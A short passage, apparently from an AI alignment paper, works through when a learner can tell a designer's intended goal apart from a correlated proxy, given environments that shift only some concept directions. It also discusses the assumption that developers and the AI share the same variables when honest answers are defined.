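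If the changes span fewer directions than there are concepts, only some goals are recoverable. Suppose there are three concepts and the environments change the distribution along only two directions, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The learner can recover c₁ + c₂ and c₃, up to a linear map and a shift, but not c₁ by itself. This is enough if the designer's goal is c₁ + c₂, but if the goal is c₁ and the proxy is c₂, these environments don't separate them. The concept-based approach therefore doesn't require one intervention per causal variable, but at least one environment must change the goal differently from the proxy.

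The approach also assumes that the designer's goal is a function of the concepts that generate the data. Friedl and colleagues similarly assume that the developers and the AI system have the same set of variables. They point out that without this assumption, even the definition of an honest answer becomes unclear, because a question may refer to something missing from the system's model of the world. A goal with no counterpart among the recovered concepts would raise the same difficulty.
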